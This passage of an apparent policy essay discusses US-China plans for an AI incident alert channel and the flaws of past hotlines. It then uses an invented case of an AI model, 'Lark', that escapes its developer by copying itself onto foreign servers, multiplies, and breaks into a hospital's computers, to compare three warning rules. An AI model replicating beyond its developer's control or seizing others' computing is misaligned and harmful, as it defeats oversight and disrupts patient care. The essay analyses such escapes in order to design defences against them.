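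After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China at least agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's statement used the term "AI incidents", while the White House called them "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

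On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described the meeting as warm but reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

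A warning between the United States and China might not get through in time, judging by their earlier channels. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. Calls on a separate telephone link between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. In that time, a chain of AI copies like the one in Palisade's test could add more than 50 copies.

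Karson and Koh would avoid some of these failures by housing the new channel in civilian agencies and using it regularly between emergencies. They would limit it to technical facts and exclude attacks that one side clearly attributes to the other's government. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't need to trust each other before setting up such a mechanism, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. There are signs that they do. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Lim and Kok also point out that the involvement of private companies is missing, which matters a great deal because a company will often be the first to know about an incident.

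Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, unlike Article 17. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, and the United States has stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol. But a warning reveals less about the sender's motives when a rule requires it, because the sender can point to the rule. A voluntary warning always invites the question of why the government chose to send it. The two approaches are compatible, since the United States and China could begin with a voluntary channel while other countries accept a duty among themselves.

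### One escape under three triggers

In this invented case, Lark is an AI model whose developer works in Northland and keeps the weights secret. At hour 0, the developer's engineers discover that Lark has set up one working copy of itself on a rented server in Eastland and another in Westland. They cannot stop either copy, and neither has done harm so far.

If nobody intervenes, the number of copies doubles every 24 hours, from two at hour 0 to four at hour 24 and 16 at hour 72. The third copy appears at about hour 14. At hour 40, the original copy in Westland breaks into a hospital's computers to use their chips, and the hospital cannot open its patient records for a day.

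At hour 10, a worried employee telephones Northland's cyber agency and gives the addresses of the two servers. Officials act promptly once a rule requires it, the developer uses all the time it is allowed, and nobody does more than the rule demands. The three rules are:

- **Article 17's wording.** Northland must warn other countries when it knows of an escape that is likely to do significant harm there. The harm may be to people, property or essential services instead of biodiversity.
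- **A health-style checklist.** Northland must warn other countries when it knows that a developer has lost control of a working copy, whether or not harm is likely.
- **A fixed deadline.** The developer must report the escape to Northland within 24 hours of discovering it and explain how to recognise a copy. Northland has no duty to tell anyone else.

| | Article 17's wording | Health-style checklist | Fixed deadline |
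|---|---|---|---|
| By hour 1 | Nothing, because Northland does not know. | Nothing, because Northland does not know. | The developer starts writing its report. |
| By hour 24 | Northland has known since hour 10 but sees no evidence of likely harm, so it warns nobody. Four copies are running. | Northland warns both countries at hour 12. Cloud companies switch off the two original copies by hour 16, but the third is still running. | Northland receives a full report and keeps it. Four copies are running. |
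| By hour 72 | Northland warns both countries at hour 42, after the hospital attack. They begin to search when there are about seven copies. | The hospital attack never happens. The third copy has become about five, and nobody outside the developer knows how to recognise them. | Westland is investigating the hospital attack by itself. Eastland has heard nothing. Up to 16 copies are running. |

Under Article 17's wording, Westland receives its warning two hours after the attack that the warning should have helped prevent. A careful official who considered how serious the harm could be might instead have warned both countries at hour 10, but the wording would also let a less careful official wait.

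The checklist does best by a wide margin, although it depends on luck. If the employee had not telephoned, Northland would have known nothing until the hospital attack at the earliest. The checklist would also have required a warning even if both copies had crashed by themselves at hour 5, and Northland might have had to spend the next day explaining to its neighbours why there was nothing to find.

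The developer's deadline produces the best information, but that information is used the least, because Northland's officials have everything that Eastland and Westland need and no obligation to send it.

The checklist and the deadline would work much better together. Suppose the developer had to telephone Northland within an hour and send the hashes and addresses as soon as it had them, and Northland had to pass on the warning without waiting for signs of harm. Eastland and Westland could get the warning by hour 2, and cloud companies could switch off both copies by hour 6, about eight hours before the third copy appeared.

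The developer could act even faster by calling the two cloud companies itself. None of the three rules requires this, though it might have ended the escape within the first hour. Lawmakers should require it, perhaps except where the developer has good reason to think the cloud company would keep the copy. The developer should still warn governments, since it might have found only two of three copies.

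The outcome would have been different if Lark's weights had been public and an anonymous user had launched it. No engineers would have made the discovery at hour 0, and no employee would have telephoned at hour 10. The hospital's staff would probably have been the first to notice, at hour 40. Under the checklist or Article 17's wording, Westland would have had no duty to warn Eastland unless lawmakers had also placed a duty on the country that finds a copy.
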